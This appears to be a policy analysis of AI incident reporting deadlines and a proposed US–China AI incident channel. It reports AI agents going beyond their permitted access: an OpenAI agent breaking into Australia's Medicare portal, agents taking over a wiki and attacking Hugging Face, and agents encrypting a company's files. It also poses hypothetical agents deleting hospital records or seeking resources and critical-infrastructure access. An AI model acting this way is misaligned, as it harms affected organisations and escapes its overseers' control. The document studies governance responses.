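For a launch, then, "immediately" had to mean within the first few minutes, with whatever the sender knew by then. The agreement used the same word for events that could allow more time. If thieves had taken a warhead from a store, a message some hours later could still have been useful, because nobody was about to retaliate.

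### The steps of an AI notice

The military that launches a missile by mistake also discovers the mistake and reports to the leader who sends the message. An AI notice has to pass through more hands:

1. An AI system does something harmful or alarming.
2. Someone discovers it.
3. The developer reports it to its own government.
4. That government decides to notify the other government.
5. The notice reaches someone in the other country who can act on it.

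No step can start until the previous one has finished, so the delays add up.

A developer may learn of an incident only when the victim discloses it. OpenAI learned of its agents' second breakout only through Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The developer's report depends on how the company classifies the event. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew but did not disclose it, and the company later said the activity did not amount to a security incident, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Fortune (2026) reported that unnamed employees had told Reuters that executives pressed them to keep quiet, and that OpenAI denied its lawyers had pressured anyone.

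Whatever happened inside OpenAI, how it classified an incident affected how it disclosed it. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what people intended, as a research question for its publications. In the Hugging Face case, it followed a security playbook and told the public the next day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Research can take months to publish, so an incident that a company files as research may have no deadline.

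Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Both governments would therefore have to wait for companies that report late.

The last step requires an office that can understand the notice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and authorize a response, the two leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

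### How long the law gives developers

Current rules mostly govern the third step, the report to a developer's own government:

| Rule | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident" |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | About 72 hours | The developer learns of a safety incident |
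| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other networks | The network's operator discovers a fairly serious incident |

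The definition of an incident limits California's law more than its seemingly generous deadlines do. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The other reportable incidents are catastrophic harm and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The law would usually set no deadline for reporting an agent that quietly entered a foreign ministry's website.

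The EU code is voluntary, though developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The code requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved.

China's deadlines are by far the shortest, but they apply mainly to the operator of the affected network. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company, the company might have to tell the authorities within an hour. The Chinese government could then learn of the intrusion days before the developer had to tell anyone in the United States. The rules are less helpful when a Chinese laboratory's agent causes trouble abroad. A separate 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to report illegal content to the government, according to Wei and Heim, but an intrusion into a foreign server is not illegal content.

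GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) favors a common notification deadline of about 72 hours, arguing that it would match practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health. But in at least two of these industries, the first warning is due much sooner. An American nuclear plant must call its regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency, and an airline must notify accident investigators immediately. Three days may be reasonable for a written account of an AI incident, but it is a long time to leave a victim unaware of an open security hole.

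### Two designs for developer reporting

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a shorter deadline. A developer would have to notify a government agency of an incident immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. Once notified, the agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

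This definition saves time because the developer decides in advance what counts as an incident. If the case claims that a model cannot break into a well-defended network, one successful break-in triggers a report, and nobody has to estimate the damage first. But few events would count as incidents under a vague or modest case. Ortega's design also covers only publicly released systems, and many of the 2026 incidents happened in tests or involved internal models. He notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use.

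Wei and Heim compare reporting systems along seven dimensions, including who reports, whether reporting is mandatory, whether the reporter stays anonymous and what the recipient does afterwards. Their framework is not built around a deadline. They base their advice on nine American industries, among them aviation, dams and pesticides, where several reporting systems often operate side by side, and they note that information has to flow between those systems. A report that reaches the wrong agency on time may therefore still reach the right one late.

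Ortega's 24-hour rule would suit severe incidents at a few large developers, with voluntary channels for near misses alongside it.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, advises against reporting timelines too short for "thorough analysis". A developer that reports in a hurry may name the wrong model or cause, and Anthropic had to correct its explanation of its July incidents even after a review. But a first notice can give the facts and leave the cause to a later report.

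### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Most of the steps can be dated from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the timeline.

The agent had been researching medical spending. It was an internal OpenAI system without a public model's usual safeguards, and it had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it found that it could run commands on the Medicare server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the program's internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. In San Francisco it was still 18 June, the date Prime Minister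 Anthony Albanese gave, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

| Step | When (Australian time) | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | At least 29 days |
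| Agency staff see the email | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | About 36 hours |
| Agency takes the portal offline | 15 September, 6 p.m. | Just over 4 days |
| Prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 4 days |

Discovery was the slowest step, taking up to 54 of the 88 days between the break-in and the portal going offline. The exact day on which OpenAI found the breach is unclear, but the company has said it learned of it only in August, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Even if that was 1 August, discovery took 43 days, and the company then took 40 to decide to write. Australian government systems also missed the breach, and Albanese said the investigation would ask why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

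OpenAI's delay in August and September is harder to excuse, because by then it knew which agency to warn. A 72-hour rule counted from 12 August would have produced a notice by 15 August, 26 days before the actual one. Ortega's 24-hour limit would have produced it two days earlier still. Neither rule could have shortened the weeks before discovery, and neither would have applied, because the agent was an internal system and the law did not require a report. The Standard reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notifying was at their discretion and that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches.

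The email then went to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody opened it for a day and a half. Staff spent the following days, including a weekend, checking that the flaw was real, and rated the impact "low". That rating was probably fair for the files the agent had read, but the flaw stayed open for anyone else to find. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it has shrunk to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

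Senior contact did not speed up the notice. According to HeadTopics, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, but the government did not learn of the breach then. Altman may not have known about it either. The example counts against relying on leaders to pass on incidents when they happen to meet.

This was still a shorter route than a US–China notice would take, because OpenAI wrote directly to the affected agency and no government had to decide whether to notify another. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, OpenAI might have told Washington, which would have had to decide when to send a notice and what to say before Beijing could start checking its servers. If a company prefers to write directly to a foreign victim, the channel's rules could allow that, provided the company tells its own government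 at the same time. Washington could then confirm the message if Beijing doubted it.

OpenAI now has a voluntary timetable for telling the public about unexpected model behaviour. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets as six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), this last group is meant especially for cases involving third parties and would have included the attack on Hugging Face. So the incidents most likely to concern a foreign government have no deadline.

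On 18 September a ministerial aide in Canberra who had read about the targets asked whether OpenAI might publish the Medicare breach before the government was ready. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Between rivals, the affected government should hear before the public does, but the rule should also limit how long publication can wait. Otherwise a government could keep the incident secret by refusing to agree.

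In November Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, including mandatory reporting of AI incidents within set time limits, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The length of those limits is still unclear. HeadTopics reported that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. That would encourage prompt reports, but a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to search its records sooner. Rules about monitoring would have more effect on the 54 days.

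*Incident reporting* does count from the event itself, and suggests that governments report serious AI incidents to one another within 48 hours. The rule would cover death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour. People usually notice harm of that size quickly, so the deadline is less strict than it looks. In the Medicare breach, however, the deadline would have expired on 21 June, before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

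### Events at machine speed

Some AI incidents may be over before any government could approve a message. In the attack that David Kennedy described, AI agents encrypted a company's files within 14 minutes. A notice between governments would not have saved those files, but it could have helped the next victim.

Standing instructions, which are orders given in advance that let a duty officer act when certain conditions are met, could save much of the time spent on approval. Washington could authorize technical staff to notify Beijing whenever a developer confirmed that its agent had run commands on a Chinese system and could not show that the agent had stopped. The officer would send an agreed form giving the time, the network addresses, the fingerprints of any files left behind and a number to call, and would tell senior officials at the same time. Any statement about the cause, or about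 which government was responsible, would still need political approval.

Missile launch notices are a partial precedent. The president had to approve ordinary hot line messages, but the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle launch notices as routine business. Karson and Koh suggest a similar route for AI, in which China's internet regulator could pass notices to technical experts without first sending them to political leaders.

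Leaders have good reasons to hesitate, since a mistaken notice could start a crisis and a careless one could reveal how American agencies had detected the agent. The duty officer may also not know about secret operations. If an intelligence agency had sent the intruder, an honest notice would expose a spy mission, and a notice calling it a runaway research agent would be false. The instructions would therefore need to include a quick check with the intelligence agencies. A fixed limit, perhaps half an hour, would keep the check from becoming the political approval that the instructions were meant to replace.

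Having an officer who can telephone the developer before sending an alert seems worth the delay. A developer's monitor could alert the other side directly and save a few more minutes, but monitors raise false alarms, as NORAD's computers did in 1979.

The Australian case shows that the recipient also needs standing instructions. A security team might have the authority to take a statistics page offline as soon as a trusted notice arrived and check the details afterwards. The same rule would be dangerous for a hospital or a power grid, because a hostile government could use a false notice to trick a rival into shutting down its own systems.

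Speed may matter less for preventing a war than for limiting damage. In 1971 both had the same deadline, because the recipient had to decide whether to retaliate before the missile landed. A government whose hospitals have lost their files can still retaliate a week later, so a notice that arrives within a day would probably come in time to affect its decision, even if far too late to protect the files. The exception is an attack on nuclear command or missile warning systems, where leaders might fear losing the ability to respond and even an hour's delay could be too long.

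### Slow failures and late discoveries

Other failures have no obvious starting moment. Model drift, for example, is a gradual decline in a system's performance as the world or its inputs change. If software that screens cargo for both countries' ports misses slightly more dangerous goods every month, the total may be alarming after a year, but an official asked to notify "immediately" could not tell when the duty had begun.

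Karson and Koh limit incidents to discrete events that need an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude gradual degradation and drift because these need sustained work. The exclusion reduces the number of notices and spares officials from arguing over when a slow decline became an emergency.

Reserving urgent notices for fast failures leaves a gap. Slow failures such as drift can also do great harm, and each government may see only its own part of the pattern. In another IAPS paper, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. The meetings would combine routine information sharing with procedures for notification and reviews after incidents. They would be a good place to discuss drift, because experts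 could compare several months of figures and agree on tests.

A flaw may exist for months before anyone discovers it. The 1971 requirement to give notice "immediately" would still work if governments counted from the date of discovery. Wei and Heim distinguish an issue, meaning a dangerous condition such as a flaw, from an incident, in which the condition causes harm or nearly does. An agreement limited to incidents would exclude a flaw that nobody had yet exploited, even if a warning could prevent harm.

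Periodic reports would be too slow for such a flaw. If OpenAI had saved the Medicare breach for a quarterly report due on 30 September, the Australian government would have heard 49 days after 12 August, 20 days later than it did. When the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on AI development, IAPS advised adding reports outside the schedule, because rapid advances might happen between scheduled reports.

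A workable test is whether the recipient could do something useful before the next regular report, such as closing a security hole, taking a system offline or warning a hospital. If so, the sender should notify it at once, however old the flaw is. If both sides would only study the problem, the notice can wait for the regular meeting. A gradual decline in a system's performance can become urgent, for example when cargo software starts to miss explosives, so the two governments could agree in advance on a threshold for immediate notice.

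Governments may find periodic reports harder to accept than emergency notices, because a schedule removes the option of staying silent. A government that writes "nothing to report" every three months makes a claim about its companies that a leak or an old server log could later disprove. Some would refuse for that reason. Limiting each report to what the government had learned from its companies by a certain date, and letting it add older incidents later without penalty, could reduce the risk.

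## The US–China AI incident channel and proposals for its rules

Two months after the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, neither government had published a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, or the name of the office that would receive reports. The channel took shape over three meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026.

### From Beijing to Washington

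The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, after President Joe Biden and Xi agreed on expert talks in 2023, as Ruhl recounts in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024).

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Karson and Koh report that Treasury Secretary Bessent expected discussions on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors to start "within the next four to eight weeks". The first session of the dialogue took place about four months after the visit.

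On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out US export controls on chips, and Beijing had not said by the next day whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also led the AI session.

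Trump and Xi approved the channel in Washington on 25 September. China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described much the same outcome but called the technology "super intelligence". It said the leaders had agreed on that term, though the Chinese statement still used "AI". American officials use the two terms interchangeably, so the difference probably does not narrow the channel's scope.

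The two sides' accounts also differed slightly on timing. Xinhua reported that the next round would take place in November, while the White House said "by November" (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). The lack of a common text is a bigger problem. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In 1971 the US and Soviet governments signed the same nine articles, so they could at least refer to the same wording in a dispute.

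### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments were still setting up the channel. The news agency Report (2026), citing the official text of the speech, wrote that each side would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) described the same passage as covering serious incidents "involving AI". Under Report's wording, Beijing would not be expected to warn Washington about a dangerous agent from a third country.

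Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, and the Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

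The most specific AI result came out a few days later, when Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In 2024, Biden and Xi had issued a narrower statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

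Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### The November round

The next dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The two teams had reportedly met online and in person to settle the agenda and participants, again as part of the trade talks. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in Caixin, still described the round as due that month. He wanted the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system.

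There seems to be no public report that the meeting took place. Neither government has announced which incidents are serious enough to report, who will staff the channel or what the recipient must do after an alert. EconoTimes noted these gaps ten days before the planned meeting. If the November round slipped or settled little, the leaders' next chance to address the channel is the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

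### The lines that already exist

Washington and Beijing have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and a military line, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. Neither has a good record in a crisis. According to Karson and Koh, calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. The Belgrade case is the most discouraging precedent for an incident channel because Washington said the bombing was a mistake, so the message it had to send was much like the accident notices under the 1971 agreement.

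The military line stayed unused in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Accounts differ on whether China formally suspended the line, but an American officer with an urgent message would have been no better off either way. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended it in August 2022 and agreed to reopen it in November 2023, with limited contact since. Karson and Koh write that China never formally suspended it but made it unusable by canceling related military talks.

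Even when the line is open, a call requires 48 hours' notice. The attack on Hugging Face took less than three days, so a call requested when it began would have come near its end.

Ruhl gives a more encouraging example from 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the military line to reassure his Chinese counterpart, allegedly telling him that he would call before any attack. Ruhl adds that hotlines are hard to judge because governments keep most crisis communications secret.

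Military contacts between the United States and China had improved by November 2026. A working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers met in Shanghai later that month to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two governments had agreed in September to speed up work on a memorandum about crisis communication.

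### An AI Incidents Measures Agreement

Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, proposed an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" in June 2024, naming the 1971 agreement as a model. The two governments would promise to tell each other about incidents involving civilian and military AI systems, over a new communication line or the existing ones. The agreement could also require notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI, a provision modeled on the 1971 duty to announce missile launches.

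He gives two examples of calls the line might carry. In one, an American autonomous system in the South China Sea loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and Washington tells Beijing that whatever the system does next is unintended. In the other, China learns that a third country's most advanced AI is gathering resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure, and calls the United States so that they can act together.

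The swarm example closely follows Article 2 of the 1971 agreement because the failed system is the notifier's own. The stock market example is more like Article 3. Bessent's description of the 2026 channel would cover the swarm if the American military's systems count as "its models", but it would not cover the third country's AI.

Ruhl's proposal does not define an incident, set a deadline or specify who judges whether an event is serious. He treats it as one of several confidence-building measures with support on both sides. The US National Security Commission on AI had suggested an agreement on autonomous systems modeled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, had praised the 1972 agreement as a model for managing the rivalry.

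### The two IAPS designs

IAPS has published two complementary designs. Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings, partly to settle shared definitions of AI risks and incidents. A coordinating group would oversee military and civilian subgroups, which would include technical officials and people from industry. Including industry makes sense because companies hold most of the evidence about AI incidents.

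The military maritime talks, which they use as a model, have brought officers together regularly for many years, including in Shanghai while Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen. But China canceled the talks in August 2022 in response to Pelosi's visit. Regular talks can help officials get to know each other, but a government can also cancel them in protest.

Karson and Koh try to protect their notification channel from this by keeping it small and civilian. The State Department would lead the American side, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. One version would copy the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

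Notices would be voluntary and would not attribute incidents to anyone. Both sides would fill in a shared template, and officials would exchange routine messages to make sure the channel worked before an emergency. Karson and Koh think the two governments should start before their domestic reporting systems are complete, because those could take too long.

The governments have so far chosen different hosts. The trade negotiators set up the AI dialogue, and the Treasury leads it on the American side. The Treasury has neither the State Department's experience of running a notification center nor CAISI's technical knowledge. The arrangement may be temporary, since Bessent could hand the daily work to another agency, but it ties the channel more closely to tariffs and chips than the IAPS design would.

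A voluntary channel would let a government stay silent about an embarrassing incident without breaking a promise. But China might refuse to sign an agreement that made notification binding.

### The eight-criterion test

None of these designs gives officials a procedure for deciding whether an event is serious enough. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) provides one, though it is meant for international responses in general and not for the US–China channel. Officials assess each incident against eight criteria and put it into one of three classes. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

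Gomez and colleagues would automatically classify three kinds of event as "escalate", whether or not anyone has been harmed: an AI system helps someone with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of its system. They borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization, whose member states must report even a single case of smallpox.

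They tested the criteria on ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI played an identifiable part, but less well for harms that build up gradually, such as psychological harm to chatbot users.

A state-sponsored spying campaign that used AI went straight to "escalate", which conflicts with the IAPS design because Karson and Koh would keep incidents clearly caused by the other state out of the channel. Gomez and colleagues ask whether an incident needs international attention, and espionage may well need attention from allies rather than from the government behind it.

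### A hospital outage, step by step

Suppose an American company's research agent, while gathering medical statistics, breaks into the network of a hospital in China and deletes files that its patient records depend on. The hospital turns ambulances away for two days. Nobody is known to have died.

| Criterion | Answer for the hospital | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help to cause the event? | Yes, according to the developer's records | Continue |
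| 2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of event? | No, because the hospital is civilian | Continue |
| 3. Is it one of the three immediate triggers? | Perhaps, if the developer lost control of the agent | If yes, escalate |
| 4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? | Yes, if the agent used the same flaw at other clinics | Assess them together |
| 5. Has recognized harm occurred, and is it severe? | Harm has occurred, but two days without deaths may fall short of "severe" | Continue |
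| 6. Does containing it require international coordination? | Yes, because the agent runs in the United States and the damage is in China | Escalate if the harm is severe, otherwise alert |
| 7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Probably not, even if the records are lost | No change |
| 8. Was it a near miss that exposed a wider problem? | No, but it would have been if staff had stopped the agent in time | Alert in that case |

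The hospital case is therefore at least an "alert", and it becomes "escalate" if patients die or the developer has lost control. The word "control" is open to interpretation. In several of the 2026 incidents, the developer could have stopped its agent at any time but did not know what the agent was doing. A cautious official would count that as lost control because the developer would not have known to stop the agent, but a company's lawyer might disagree.

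The result also depends on who applies the test. On the first day, the hospital's staff see only missing files and might blame ordinary criminals, and a Chinese official working from their report could discard the case at the first criterion. The developer's records would show that an AI agent was responsible, but only if somebody checked them. Gomez and colleagues likewise found in their own trials that the thresholds cannot work unless someone has the necessary data and the terms have agreed definitions.

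They suggest the European Union's reporting rules for financial firms as a model for thresholds that officials can measure. Those rules use criteria such as the share of customers affected, whether a disruption lasts more than 24 hours and whether it reaches two or more member states. A duty officer could apply a 24-hour limit to the hospital without estimating how severe the harm was. Such a limit would work better as a backstop than as the main trigger, because much of the damage is done by the time the hospital reaches it.

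The second criterion would need to change for a US–China channel. Gomez and colleagues add no exclusions but follow existing regulations, many of which leave out military AI, so a case of military targeting was classified as "discard". If the agent had instead disabled computers at a Chinese missile base, the test could also discard that incident, even though it is the kind most likely to start a war.

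### The proposals beside the 1971 text

The IAPS dialogue does not appear in the table because it would leave the terms of notification for its members to negotiate.

| | 1971 agreement | 2026 channel, as officials describe it | Ruhl | Karson and Koh | Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Nuclear incidents and warning signs that could lead to nuclear war; launches toward the other side | "Serious incidents", undefined | AI incidents, undefined; perhaps training runs and new military systems | Sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response | Eight criteria, with three immediate triggers |
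| Who notifies | The side that knows of the event, or plans the launch | The side whose models are involved | Either side, including about a third country's AI | Either side, if it chooses | Not assigned |
| Content | Not specified | Not published | Not specified | Technical facts on a shared template, without attribution | Not specified |
| Deadline | "Immediately", or "in advance" for launches | "Promptly" | Not specified | None fixed | Not specified |
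| Channel | Hot line | Direct channel, offices not named | New or existing hotlines | Civilian agencies | None |
| Status | Binding, without penalties | Announced by both governments, no common text | A signed agreement | Voluntary | A method of assessment |

Karson and Koh come closest to proposing a usable trigger for the channel, but the phrase "large-scale" could exclude the hospital. Closing one emergency department endangers lives and requires an urgent response, though perhaps only a local one. The governments could add the three immediate triggers used by Gomez and colleagues and drop the "large-scale" requirement for hospitals, power networks and other critical services. Neither change would require them to agree in advance on how much harm warrants using the channel.

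### The critics' case

Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told AFP that the important questions were whether the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. He listed a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash as possible incidents. Each would involve different officials. If Washington thinks the channel covers thefts and Beijing thinks it covers intrusions, either government may see the other's silence as bad faith.

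Distrust could make the channel useless even with good definitions. An official who receives a notice has to decide whether it is honest, and the history of the existing lines gives American officials reason to doubt that anyone will reply.

The channel could also become a bargaining tool. Karson and Koh acknowledge that China has sought concessions in return for joining earlier arrangements. If AI talks remain part of the trade talks, either side could threaten to stop answering alerts during a dispute over tariffs, rare earths or chips. That threat would be easy to carry out if the channel were voluntary.

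Karson and Koh answer that neither side will use the channel as leverage if both think they need it. There is some evidence that both do. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken about the danger of losing control of technology. In the United States, the limited release of Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have prompted an executive order to strengthen oversight of advanced models. But the two governments could agree on the risk and still disagree about how much the channel reduces it. China had a clear interest in avoiding war in 2001, but the call about Hainan went unanswered.

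Defenders of the channel can also point out that the nuclear hot line opened in 1963 with almost no rules. The list of events to report followed in 1971, and the codes came in 1976. By that standard, a channel without published rules after two months is not unusual. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" because it is unclear how either government would otherwise reassure the other after an incident like the OpenAI hacks.

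This reply makes a fair point that definitions can wait, but it is less persuasive about whether anyone will answer. Washington and Moscow had few rules when they used their hotline during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, four years before they agreed on which nuclear events to report, but both sides replied. Before they settle what an AI incident is, the American and Chinese governments could each name a duty office and promise that it will acknowledge every message, even when their leaders are not on speaking terms.
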